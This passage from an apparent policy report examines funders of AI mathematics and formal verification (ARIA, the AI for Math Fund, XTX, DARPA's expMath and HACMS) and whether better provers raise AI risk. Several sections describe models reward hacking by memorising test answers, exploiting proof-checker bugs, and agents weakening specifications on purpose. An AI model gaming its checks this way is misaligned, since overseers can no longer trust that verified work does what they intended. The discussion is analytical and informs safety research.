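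The call scheduled the first projects to begin on 1 September 2026, so a team on schedule would have finished its first eight-week cycle in late October. ARIA has not yet reported results on its programme page. It still accepts blue-team applications and reviews them in quarterly batches, but Ammann's funding page does not yet give dates for the next batch.

### Why ARIA wants AI companies to use the tools

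ARIA plans to release the toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple wants AI companies to train their models with it. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple says these companies are eager for hard new training tasks. Verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol could be such a task, and the companies could use the toolkit "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". In 2024, by contrast, ARIA had wanted to keep both the proof-finding AI and the ideas behind it secret.

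ARIA had always intended to publish the languages and the proof checker, so its policy on the tools has changed less than it may appear. It now has another reason to publish them, and it no longer plans to build the prover itself. AI companies will do that, outside any ARIA security rules, and the published tools should help them.

Dalrymple's reason for welcoming this is that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. Developers often train a model to program by running tests on its code and rewarding it when the code passes. Let $f$ be the model's program, $S(x, f(x))$ the requirement that its output on input $x$ is correct, and $T$ the finite set of test inputs. The model earns its reward if

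$$S(x, f(x)) \ \text{ for every } x \in T.$$

A program that has memorised the right answers for $T$ and fails on everything else will do. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. When a proof checker decides the reward, the model has to prove

$$S(x, f(x)) \ \text{ for every possible } x,$$

and memorising a few answers no longer works.

This is a real advantage, but a model can still cheat in other ways. If $S$ is too weak, as in the sorting example, the model can return an empty list with a valid proof. It may also exploit a bug in the checker to get an invalid proof accepted. The 2026 call includes a warning that reinforcement learning (training by reward) creates strong pressure to find loopholes in a checker, and Ammann invites teams to verify the checkers.

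Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win". Companies get useful training tasks, and if their next models are better at proving things with ARIA's tools, the tools become more valuable. ARIA also benefits from machine-learning work for which it had budgeted £18 million.

### Training material for stronger models

A reward that is hard to cheat is also better for making a model more capable, which is a problem for this argument. A company can let a model attempt the same kind of task millions of times and reward only real successes, without paying anyone to mark the answers. In learning to verify firewalls, the model may also learn to find weaknesses in software. To prove a program secure, it has to consider every input that might break the program, and a failed proof can reveal a weakness that an attacker could use.

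ARIA's cybersecurity funding adds to the supply of training material. Blue teams own the software they write, but Ammann requires them to publish all their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect the claims. This rule is sensible for security software, and it also gives every AI developer worked examples of how to verify real systems. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* also lists grants of up to £500,000, including one to the company Galois for FV-Spec, a large benchmark for software verification. Developers can use such benchmarks to find out what their models can't yet do.

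How much this matters depends on what the companies would have had anyway, which makes Dalrymple's position awkward. ARIA cancelled the grant because it expected the abilities to come by default. If they do, the companies don't need ARIA's tools to develop them, and the tools add little risk but also little benefit to training. If the tools prove "invaluable" to the companies, as Dalrymple suggests they could, ARIA is helping to make frontier models stronger.

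Both claims could be true if companies will build models that reason very well whatever ARIA does, and the toolkit mainly affects whether those models are good at producing secure software. That would be differential progress, and it seems plausible. But neither Dalrymple in the interview nor Ammann in the 2026 thesis makes this argument or offers evidence on how far practice at proving things carries over to other skills.

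Ammann argues that defenders will gain the advantage if they can use AI to produce verified code at scale. Even if that is right, attackers may benefit first. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann observes that defenders have to fit every repair around old systems that must keep running, so known flaws stay unfixed for some time. Verified replacements will meet similar delays, while an attacker can use a better model on the day it comes out. ARIA prefers components that operators can add without redesigning a whole system, which should shorten these delays.

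Based on its new view of dual-use AI, ARIA could also reply that keeping the toolkit from AI companies would protect very little if dangerous models are already openly available. This is a good reason to give up on secrecy but a weaker reason to help the companies train models, because a model that is already dangerous can become more dangerous.

Ammann's thesis comes closest to the subject in a passage on "stewardship", about how ARIA can ensure that the benefits of AI-enabled research are shared broadly and its downsides actively reduced. ARIA assigned questions like this to a part of the programme that draws on the social sciences. It can't rely on conditions like those on the £18 million grant, because an open-source licence lets anyone use the software for any purpose.

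### How far the plan depends on alignment

The new plan also depends more on the good behaviour of AI systems than the gatekeeper design did. That design kept the most powerful AI in a secure box, where it produced only solutions and certificates. In the 2026 plan, fleets of frontier agents help people write models and specifications as well as proofs. A checker will catch a bad proof, but if an agent leaves a condition out of a specification, by mistake or on purpose, the checker will accept a valid proof of the weaker claim.

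Ammann lists this dependence among the programme's open questions. ARIA assumes that agents can greatly speed up the work without anyone trusting them blindly, but how much they can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, meaning how consistently they do what people intend. The programme is therefore monitoring how well alignment methods carry over to much more capable systems or new kinds of AI. It has also left open whether to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, proof checkers will still work, but people will have to write and audit much more of each specification themselves, and the companies will still be free to train those models with the toolkit.

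## Do the philanthropies behind AI mathematics give safety as a reason?

The philanthropies that pay for AI mathematics give safety as a reason, but they mean safer software, cars and aircraft. None appears to have said that it funds provers to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The AI for Math Fund, one of the largest programmes, requires its grantees to publish everything they make, whereas ARIA planned to keep the prover from its machine-learning grant, and the ideas behind it, secure.

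### The money so far

The trading firm XTX Markets committed $9.2 million to the *AI for Math Fund* when the fund opened in December 2024. The University of Cambridge reports that the fund received 280 proposals, and that XTX doubled its commitment to $18 million because so many of them were good. Renaissance Philanthropy, which runs the fund, announced 29 grants of up to $1 million on 17 September 2025, so about one proposal in ten succeeded. The fund's winners page also gives the number as 29 but lists only 28 titles, so one project is probably missing.

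In March 2026 XTX added $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) set aside $10.5 million of the new money for a second round and $3 million for very small grants and other efforts to build the field. XTX Markets' *Philanthropy* page puts the fund at $34 million without a breakdown, so XTX may be counting something that Renaissance Philanthropy isn't. The fund planned to choose the second-round winners in August 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a list.

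In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX, gave $10 million for Lean and Mathlib, separately from the fund. The Lean developers planned to use their half to let people work with Lean in something closer to ordinary language. Part of Mathlib's half pays for staff. Volunteers had been reviewing contributions to the library, which Renaissance Philanthropy says limited how fast it could grow. The new Mathlib Initiative hires professional reviewers and builds software to speed up their work.

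### Tools that nobody has a reason to build

The donors fund AI mathematics mainly because they want more mathematics, sooner. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), Tom Kalil, chief executive of Renaissance Philanthropy, described the goal as a "copilot" for mathematicians, like the assistants programmers already had. He added that the AI itself might eventually make discoveries.

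The fund also makes an economic argument. It looks for projects that matter to the field but no single university or company has an incentive to do. Suppose a program that lets language models run Lean reliably costs $500,000 to build and would save each of 100 research groups $20,000. Together the groups would save $2 million, but none of them would spend $500,000 to save $20,000. A donor who pays for the program and gives it away creates four times as much value as it costs.

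On the day the fund opened, Morrison (2024) listed a dozen tools of this kind that were missing from Lean's basic infrastructure, in *AI for Math fund*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. They included a standard way to connect Lean to language models and better software for extracting training data from Lean. Another participant, Shreyas Srinivas, thought that usable tools get little attention because universities don't value them when they hire. Srinivas also asked who would maintain the tools once a grant ran out, and maintenance is a weakness of grants lasting one or two years.

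The argument is stronger for shared tools than for provers, because AI companies already have many reasons to build provers, as ARIA concluded when it cancelled its grant. But if nobody else would have produced a dataset, the donor who funded it is as responsible for whatever it adds to the abilities of general-purpose models as for the mathematics that comes out of it, which is uncomfortable for anyone worried about capability spillover.

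### Better reasoning as a benefit

When the fund opened, Kalil named three things that the convergence of AI and mathematics could advance: fundamental mathematics, the reasoning capability of AI systems, and the synthesis of verifiable code. A risk-averse funder would count the second as a drawback, because gains in reasoning could carry over to AI capabilities outside mathematics. Some readers of the launch announcement doubted that anyone should want to speed up AI mathematics.

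In *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, Jasutan's news item about a grant to Imperial College London, Kalil again hopes for new theorems, better reasoning in AI models, and stronger hardware and software security. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA came with a warning about misuse, but Kalil presents stronger reasoning and safer code as two benefits of the same work and doesn't suggest that one might undermine the other.

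The fullest public case for the fund is Kalil's April 2025 essay *Proof Positive*, which begins with mistakes in mathematics. Researchers at Imperial were translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check when they found that a 1965 proof by Norbert Roby, which the work relied on, was invalid because of a missing symbol. Kalil then says that a tool that can find such an error could also check encryption protocols before criminals exploit them, help developers write "foolproof, hack-proof code", and lead to safer self-driving cars and aviation controls.

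These are safety reasons in the everyday sense, and they overlap with ARIA's current work on cybersecurity. "Hack-proof" is too strong, because a proof guarantees only the properties in its specification. The essay doesn't discuss what might go wrong if AI became much more capable. This may be because Kalil thought AI was years away from producing completely new proofs at the frontier of research. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's public repository held 719 manuscripts of AI-produced mathematics, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

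### What eight of the grants buy

Two of the eight grants below pay for research on provers. UCLA describes a project with Princeton on algorithms that search for proofs, starting with "resolution" proofs, which show that a set of yes-or-no conditions can't all hold. Resolution derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C", and repeats steps like this until it reaches a contradiction. Each step is trivial to check, but it is hard to choose among the enormous number of possible steps. The team wants to find a method for choosing and then apply it to Sidorenko's conjecture, a well-known problem in combinatorics. The other grant, to the University of Cambridge, is for new neural network architectures based on abstract mathematics. It is the closest of the eight to general AI research, because a better architecture might be useful for much more than proofs.

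With Imperial's grant, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician there, is recruiting four postgraduates to write the statements of hundreds of recent research theorems in Lean. Jasutan describes these statements as training data that AI systems need to translate harder mathematics. The statements can be useful to a prover even without proofs, because it can try to prove each one and use Lean to check whether it has succeeded.

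MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery* describes a project that connects Mathlib to a number theory database. The database contains over a billion specific statements, about 10,000 times the number of results in Mathlib. Proving them all in Lean is impractical, so the team will make them available in Mathlib as formally unproved claims. A person or an AI system can then search them and prove only the few that the final argument uses. Until those are proved, a theorem that relies on them depends on the database being correct.

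Three grants are for tools. EPFL's *Advancing Mathematics with AI* (2025) describes software that will translate whole research papers into Lean. Working on a whole paper should help the software handle conventions that an author sets down pages before using them. The team says it aims to make advanced mathematics more transparent, accessible and reliable.

Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) is about a connection between Lean and Macaulay2, a program that does algebra. The two programs have complementary strengths. Suppose a Lean user knows that $x + y = 3$ and $x - y = 1$, and wants to prove that $x^2 - y^2 = 3$. An algebra program can find the identity

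$$x^2 - y^2 - 3 = (x-y)(x+y-3) + 3(x-y-1).$$

Both terms on the right are zero, so the left side is zero too. Lean only has to multiply out the brackets to confirm the identity, so the algebra program doesn't have to be trustworthy. ARIA's gatekeeper relied on the same arrangement, with a powerful AI in place of the algebra program.

The third tool is a set of AI assistants for Isabelle, another major proof assistant. In the University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving*, project leader Andrei Popescu says proof assistants are the most rigorous tools available for checking software and hardware as well as mathematics, but few people use them because writing fully formal proofs is so demanding. He considers large language models too opaque and unreliable for formal verification, and wants assistants that are as versatile as these models but use strict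 logic internally.

York's project is the only one of the eight that is mainly about software. It concerns reactive programs, which keep running and respond to their surroundings, as a lift controller does. Write $B(P)$ for the set of everything a program $P$ might do. The program "refines" a specification $S$ if $B(P) \subseteq B(S)$, meaning that it never does anything the specification forbids. A refinement law is a general rule about this relation, such as

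$$\text{if } B(P) \subseteq B(S), \text{ then } B(P \parallel R) \subseteq B(S \parallel R),$$

where $\parallel$ means that two programs run side by side. With this law, engineers who have checked the lift controller on its own don't have to check it again for every sensor they connect to it. The York team plans to train a language model on a large set of such laws, some with proofs and others with counterexamples, and use it to prove new ones.

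The fund and the researchers describe York's grant differently. In the University of York's *Researchers receive £114k For new AI project* (2025), Pedro Ribeiro says the conjectures are central to checking that software behaves as intended. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Large Language Models*, the fund's page on the project, mainly presents it as a way to advance AI for mathematical reasoning and fill a gap in training data.

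| Project | What the grant mainly buys | Safety reason in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search (UCLA and Princeton) | Prover | None |
| New neural network architectures (University of Cambridge) | Prover | None |
| Theorem statements in Lean (Imperial) | Data | Kalil mentions hardware and software security; Buzzard doesn't |
| Number theory database for Mathlib (MIT News) | Data and library | None |
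| Translation of whole papers (EPFL) | Tool | None beyond reliable mathematics |
| Lean–Macaulay2 connection (Georgia Tech) | Tool | None |
| Assistants for Isabelle (University of Sheffield) | Tool | Popescu mentions checking software and hardware |
| Laws for reactive programs (University of York) | Application to software | Ribeiro mentions checking that software behaves as intended |

Two of the eight grantees mention correct software, Kalil mentions security in connection with a third grant, and nobody mentions risks from advanced AI. These eight aren't a random sample, and university press offices write most such announcements for a general audience, so a researcher may care about safety without the announcement showing it. The UCLA project could also be useful for safety, since engineers already check chip designs with software that solves yes-or-no conditions, but UCLA gives only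 mathematical reasons for the grant.

Judging by the amounts, software verification seems to be a welcome part of the fund's work, though not the main one. York's £114,000 is less than 1% of the first $18 million, while Sheffield and its partners received about $1 million, the fund's maximum grant. The fund invited such work from the start. In *AI for Math Fund announcement*, Constantin (2024) encouraged researchers to propose AI methods for "formal verification tools", and Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* lists formal verification among the fund's aims.

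### Why XTX cares about mathematics

Outside the fund, XTX also gave £26 million in December 2025 for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in pure mathematics at seven British universities. XTX Markets (2025) justified the donation by saying that advanced mathematics is important to AI, cryptography, defence and finance, which it called strategic industries. This argument is about national prosperity, and it treats AI as an industry that Britain should be good at. XTX is a finance company that employs people trained in pure mathematics, so it would also benefit from a larger supply of them.

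In its account of its giving, XTX Markets lists AI for mathematics under its support for mathematics, next to school programmes and olympiads. It lists separately the £113 million it has granted to 32 charities with advice from Founders Pledge, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per pound. Those grants go mostly to global development and education.

XTX has also paid for open provers directly. With its support, the nonprofit Numina set out to collect and release up to a million formal problems and proofs, along with advanced reasoning models. The press release, carried by Silicon UK, justifies the project on the grounds that researchers have little access to the best models for mathematical reasoning or to their training data, so they cannot evaluate them rigorously or use them widely. This is a good argument for open science. Anyone can also use an open model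 for other purposes or train it further, which ARIA's security rules would have prevented.

XTX's latest large grant puts more weight on helping people understand the mathematics. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) announces a "Langlands Lab" under Buzzard, named after a set of conjectured links between number theory and other fields. The lab aims to produce new results checked in Lean, papers that make those results accessible to other mathematicians, and interactive tools for exploring difficult proofs.

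### Other donors

The Simons Foundation, a large American funder of basic science, is worried about AI mainly because of what it will do to mathematics. In October 2026 it launched a $15 million effort to help mathematicians "navigate the rapid rise" of AI in their field (Simons Foundation, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are partners, and OpenAI pledged $5 million. According to EconoTimes, the $15 million combines funding and other resources, and will support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. A Euronews headline, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026), links the pledge to a backlash against OpenAI's mathematical work. Paying people to check existing results probably does less to strengthen AI than paying for provers, but neither the foundation nor OpenAI appears to have chosen to fund checking for that reason.

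The Laude Institute, which funds ambitious computing research, has aims closer to those of the AI for Math Fund. It gave a team at UCLA a seed grant for an AI research partner in mathematics. Over six months the team was to produce an open-source prototype and a set of tests for research-level reasoning, then compete with seven other teams for $10 million to set up a laboratory. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who works on the project and also advises the AI for Math Fund, hopes for a "genuinely creative explorer of mathematical results" whose work is rigorously verified. The purpose of verification here is to get correct mathematics. Many of the researchers also belong to another UCLA team with a three-year, $5 million grant from DARPA, so funders with different motives are sometimes paying for work by the same people.

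### No published policy on AI risk

None of these donors appears to have published a policy on AI risk for its mathematics grants. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on the dangers of their own models don't apply to the Simons Foundation's grants to mathematicians. The rules on Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* page for 2026 cover the size and length of grants, the timetable and the sharing of results. The fund requires all code, datasets and research outputs to be open-access, whether a team is building a proof library or a new kind of neural network.

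Little can be inferred about motives from this silence. Kalil and the donors may have considered the risk and judged it small, may think that open tools help defenders most, or may never have discussed it. They have given clear reasons of their own, so there is no need to guess at hidden ones. A funder that wanted a policy on this risk could start by asking each applicant whether the work would be more useful for checking proofs or for training stronger general-purpose models. Among the eight grants, Georgia Tech's connection between Lean and an algebra program would clearly be more useful for checking proofs, while Cambridge's new architectures would need more discussion.

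## Why does DARPA pay for AI mathematics?

DARPA pays for AI mathematics because it expects faster mathematics to help keep the United States ahead in technology. In the call for proposals that opened the programme, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), DARPA writes that mathematics "arguably won World War II" through the atomic bomb, jet propulsion and the breaking of the Enigma code. The agency wants to use America's strength in AI to produce more mathematics sooner. Reducing the dangers of advanced AI is not one of the programme's goals.

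### Finding the missing lemma

DARPA hypothesizes that automating abstraction will speed up mathematics "by orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold. It mostly uses "abstraction" to mean finding good lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. The best lemmas are useful for other theorems too. Mathematicians have to find lemmas by hand and then prove them, and both steps are slow. For example, Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap that took more than a year to repair.

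DARPA therefore set two tasks. The AI must split a theorem into lemmas that together prove it. It must also translate the lemmas into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, and translate the finished proofs back so that mathematicians can read them.

To test a system, DARPA proposes removing a lemma from a paper and asking the AI to recover it. Suppose a paper proves that $\sqrt{2}$ is not a fraction. If $\sqrt{2} = a/b$ in lowest terms, then $a^2 = 2b^2$, so $a^2$ is even. The next line reads "so $a = 2c$ for some whole number $c$". That gives $b^2 = 2c^2$, so $b$ is even as well, and $a/b$ was not in lowest terms after all. The missing lemma is that if $n^2$ is even, then $n$ is even. The AI has to think of it and state it formally, for instance like this in Lean:

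```
theorem even_of_even_sq (n : ℕ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) : Even n
```

It then has to prove the lemma (if $n = 2k+1$, then $n^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1$, which is odd) and explain the proof in ordinary language.

Another system might propose that any prime number that divides $n^2$ also divides $n$. This fills the gap and is more useful, because it also works for $\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{5}$. DARPA would accept the original lemma "or equivalent", but this one is stronger, so the evaluators would have to decide whether it counts. Rejecting it would be odd, since the programme is supposed to produce lemmas that generalise.

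The target is to predict and prove the missing lemmas in 90% of test problems, a hundred times faster than a graduate student working by hand. The programme lasts 36 months, with an evaluation every six months. DARPA asked for tests in at least three fields and linked each to a famous problem, though it did not require anyone to solve these: partial differential equations (Navier–Stokes), number theory (the Riemann hypothesis) and computational complexity (P versus NP). The test material ranges from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers.

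Meeting the target would not confirm the hypothesis. If lemmas take up a share $f$ of a mathematician's working time, doing them a hundred times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/100}.$$

With $f = 0.8$, the factor is only about 4.8. A tenfold gain would require $f$ to be about 0.91, and for a hundredfold gain, lemmas would have to take up all the mathematician's time. DARPA could reply that good lemmas also save time on later problems, which is plausible, but the test doesn't measure that. Recovering a lemma from a published paper is also easier if the paper was in the AI's training data. DARPA asked applicants to guard against this, which is hard for anyone using a commercial model because companies rarely disclose what they train on.

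### Faster factoring and safer AI

DARPA argues on national security grounds that mathematics has to go faster because the country "may not have decades" to solve certain hard problems that have mathematics at their core. The first problem on its list is finding faster algorithms for factoring semiprimes, which are products of two prime numbers. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quick, but recovering 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes some searching. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as that search is impractical for the very large numbers it uses.

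Anyone with a much faster factoring algorithm can read messages that other people believe are secret. A government could also use the algorithm defensively, by finding out that its own encryption is weak and replacing it. DARPA doesn't say which use it has in mind. Its list of benefits covers both offensive and protective gains, and also includes "faster, safer, and more effective AI algorithms" and better theoretical models of cybersecurity.

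This fits DARPA's mission, which is to "create or prevent technological surprise". Both kinds of result are useful for that mission, and DARPA scores proposals partly on how well they support it. A safety-motivated funder would at least want to know who would get the factoring algorithm first.

DARPA comes closest to ARIA's reasoning in a sentence about AI that can "provably enforce consistency" with documents written in ordinary language. DARPA considers such AI necessary for meeting manufacturing, legal, ethical and software requirements. ARIA wants provers for a similar purpose, to check programs against their written requirements, but the terms of DARPA's programme don't reward this. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that applications such as software verification will not count when DARPA judges proposals or tests the resulting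 techniques.

A few days after opening the competition, DARPA described its hopes to a wider audience in *Math + AI = Tomorrow’s breakthroughs* (2025), including breakthroughs in cryptography, materials science and fluid dynamics. Programme manager Patrick Shafto again gave American technological leadership as the reason for the work, and said that the technology could put powerful mathematical tools "at everyone's fingertips".

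America's rivals could also use the work DARPA funds. DARPA strongly encouraged applicants to use permissive open-source licences, and it considered how freely other researchers could build on the results when scoring applications. It expected the work to be unclassified and did not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research. Organisations outside the United States could apply, subject to security and export rules.

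DARPA justifies openness by saying it speeds up innovation, but doesn't explain how tools that anyone can copy will keep one country ahead. Perhaps it expects American companies to benefit most because of their large computing resources. That might happen with a general research tool, but a published factoring algorithm would help anyone who wanted to read American messages. ARIA had planned to keep its prover secure because of the risk of misuse, while DARPA's call includes no comparable condition.

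### Proofs that stopped an attack

DARPA has also paid for proofs specifically to make systems harder to attack. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ARIA cites as a precedent, produced vehicle software with machine-checked proofs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers tested their methods on a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, and how Boeing engineers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

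DARPA began by giving professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it stop responding to its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that the drone discards any message that lacks valid credentials or has the wrong format. They also proved that it eventually acts on every valid message, which rules out the trivial solution of ignoring everything. The attackers had another six weeks with the new code and could not break in.

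The next test included the helicopter. Like the quadcopter team, Boeing's engineers used seL4, the verified operating-system core, to divide a computer into two compartments, one for the security-critical software and one for Linux, which had not been proven secure. DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken into that part of the aircraft. After six weeks, they had not escaped the compartment or disrupted either vehicle's operation. In a separate flight test, the helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

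The attackers also attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying. They destroyed the camera application in the Linux compartment, but the drone kept flying normally.

This is strong evidence that proofs can stop real attackers, within limits that DARPA chose in advance. HACMS covered remote attacks and assumed the hardware worked correctly. The proof about valid messages applies only to messages that reach the drone, so someone could still jam the radio. Fisher and colleagues also cite a study that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a verified compiler.

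DARPA therefore gives quite different reasons for funding proofs in HACMS and in expMath. It designed HACMS to counter a particular kind of attacker and hired people to act as one. It judges expMath by how quickly a machine can do mathematics. The two programmes could still help each other. The seL4 proof is about 480,000 lines long, and better provers could do much of the work of writing such proofs, as ARIA hopes, but DARPA doesn't use that argument to justify expMath.

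HACMS was not a programme for making AI safe, either. Its researchers also studied how to use their methods in networked weapon systems, where preventing enemies from hijacking a weapon makes it both safer and more useful for the army that owns it.

### Thirteen teams

DARPA chose 13 university-based teams for expMath in March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026). HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026), a copy of the federal record for UCLA's contract, lists 43 bids. If that number covers the whole competition, about 30% of bids succeeded.

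DARPA is paying a UCLA team up to $5.05 million over three years to build an open-source platform that splits theorems into lemmas, suggests strategies for proving them and translates between ordinary and formal language. In UCLA Mathematics' *UCLA Research Team Signs $5M Contract with DARPA for AI Research*, team member Terence Tao says he hopes that formalizing proofs at scale will open up new ways to use the mathematical literature.

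The University of Maryland and MIT received $2.6 million from DARPA. In Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*, project leader Mohammad Hajiaghayi says the team will record how experts reason, including their failed attempts, and turn the records into training material for AI. The article mentions verifying software for aircraft, healthcare and autonomous vehicles as one area where the mathematics matters.

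The University of California, Irvine, and the University of Southern California also share $2.6 million (UCI Mathematics, 2026). According to FirstIgnite, a company that promotes university research partnerships, the universities plan to bring about 20 mathematicians together twice a year and observe whether AI helps them with unsolved problems. This should test DARPA's hypothesis better than recovering already published lemmas.

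These three awards average about $3.4 million. If they are typical, DARPA is spending roughly $44 million on the 13 teams, compared with the $31.5 million that Renaissance Philanthropy reports for the AI for Math Fund.

### What the teams have produced

The most substantial product so far is Lea, open-source software for writing Lean proofs with AI. New York University leads the team that built it. In NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*, the university says that experts need anywhere from a day to several weeks to formalize a single page of mathematics by hand. Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, report a trial on a formula about partitions. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. The formula gives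 the number of partitions of $n$ as the number in front of $q^n$ after expanding this sum in powers of $q$:

$$1 + \frac{q}{(1-q)^2} + \frac{q^4}{(1-q)^2(1-q^2)^2} + \frac{q^9}{(1-q)^2(1-q^2)^2(1-q^3)^2} + \cdots$$

It comes from drawing each partition as rows of dots, one row for each number in the partition, and finding the largest square of dots that fits in the top left corner. A square of side $s$ uses $s^2$ dots, and the dots to its right and below it form two smaller partitions. Four of the five partitions of 4 have a square of side 1, and the other, 2+2, has a square of side 2. The opening 1 in the sum counts the empty partition, and each later term counts the partitions whose largest square has a particular size.

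A mathematician outlined this argument in a few chat messages, and Lea produced a complete Lean proof. The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve a definition or an approach. Real correction was needed only once, when a helper agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the result it was supposed to prove. Lean will accept a proof like that, just as it accepted the sorting program that returned an empty list.

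Lea's companion tool for papers addresses this problem with an "audited" status that only a person can give. The software removes the status if anyone later changes the statement or anything it depends on, so an old approval can't carry over to a new theorem. The person's judgement may still be wrong. Patel and colleagues have published only one case study and no comparison with other systems, so it isn't clear how much Lea improves on existing tools.

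OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the reasoning in this trial. DARPA funded the workspace around the model, which lets a mathematician intervene at any point. This is slightly surprising, because the programme's FAQ told applicants that its tests would focus on fully automated systems.

Mathematicians connected with the same project have also published research using AI. For *Typical Bohnenblust–Hille Ratios* (2026), they used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to stress-test ideas and refine estimates. For *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (2026), they used Lea to check several proofs. In both cases, people took responsibility for the results. These papers show that mathematicians find the tools useful, but not that the tools make them close to a hundred times faster. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any scores from its own evaluations.

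### After the companies got there

AI has improved much faster than DARPA expected when it designed the programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers consider expMath to use artificial intelligence (AI) for fundamentally reshaping mathematics* (2025) reported on DARPA's first notice, from February 2025. At that time, automatic translation into formal language could not yet handle problems from graduate textbooks. In November 2026, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) described how Claude had completed a project to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which DARPA had used as an example of how slowly people find and repair mistakes. The work took eleven days and produced about fourteen million lines of Lean.

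In the February 2026 slides *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto guessed that AI would reach a "Fields medal age" in 2026 and a "Millennium prize age" in 2027 or 2028. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, also list the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI. These are two of the three problems that DARPA had attached to its test fields, and both were resolved within nine months of the programme's start.

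The companies don't appear to have taken DARPA's lemma test, so they may not have met its targets. But an AI that can settle problems like these can probably recover many lemmas, and the case for paying universities to build separate provers is much weaker than it was in 2025.

Harmonic, Axiom, Math Inc. and other AI companies had already presented their technology to the teams at the programme's opening event. DARPA says the event was also meant to help create "more rigorous foundations" for AI, which could be relevant to safety, though it doesn't explain how. DARPA does not appear to have announced any change to expMath since the autumn results. In June 2026, it still described a "wide gap" between AI and research in pure mathematics on its website.

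DARPA also has a programme separate from expMath, MATHBAC, on the mathematics of communication between AI agents. It invited proposals in 2026 and limited first-phase awards to $2 million each.

Shafto's slides list four challenges for automatic formalization. The AI must preserve the meaning of the original, fill in steps that the author left out, make sure that the proof proves the claim, and turn the result back into ordinary language that people can use. Nobody is going to read fourteen million lines of Lean, so this last part of expMath's original work matters more now than when DARPA wrote its call.

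Checking that a translation keeps the original meaning matters most for safety, because an engineer can also change a safety requirement by mistake when translating it into a specification. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which members of the UCLA team co-wrote, proposes a reporting checklist for AI-produced mathematics that treats faithfulness to the original separately from the correctness of the proof. Shafto's slides list programming first among three examples of areas beyond mathematics where formalization could spread. If expMath produces better ways to check a translation, people who verify software could adopt them under its open-source licences, even though DARPA told applicants that such uses would earn them no credit.

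## Could paying for better provers make AI more dangerous?

Paying for better provers could make AI more dangerous if the work also improves AI's general reasoning and the protective uses arrive too late to make up for it. Readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, debated this worry when the AI for Math Fund opened in December 2024. One replied to Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement that it wasn't clear anyone should want to advance AI for mathematics. Another answered that such work is critical for "guaranteed safe AI", the family of approaches that includes ARIA's gatekeeper. The second reader accepted that every advance in AI abilities carries some risk, but thought mathematics a better investment than most and asked for a specific account of how it might do harm.

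The thread produced several objections but no full model. Together they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Grants for AI mathematics improve provers, or the data that developers use to train them.
2. The gains carry over to general reasoning or to AI research.
3. The carry-over brings dangerous AI systems forward.
4. Protective uses of provers don't arrive early enough to compensate.

Each premise is a matter of degree. A funder could accept the first three and still make the grant if the protective benefits are large enough and come soon enough.

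### What a grant adds

The first premise nearly describes what the AI for Math Fund does. Renaissance Philanthropy says the fund's support includes datasets "required for training AI models." The proof-search project described in UCLA's *AI for Math Fund Awards Raghu Meka* would improve provers directly, and any developer will be able to use Imperial's dataset and EPFL's tools.

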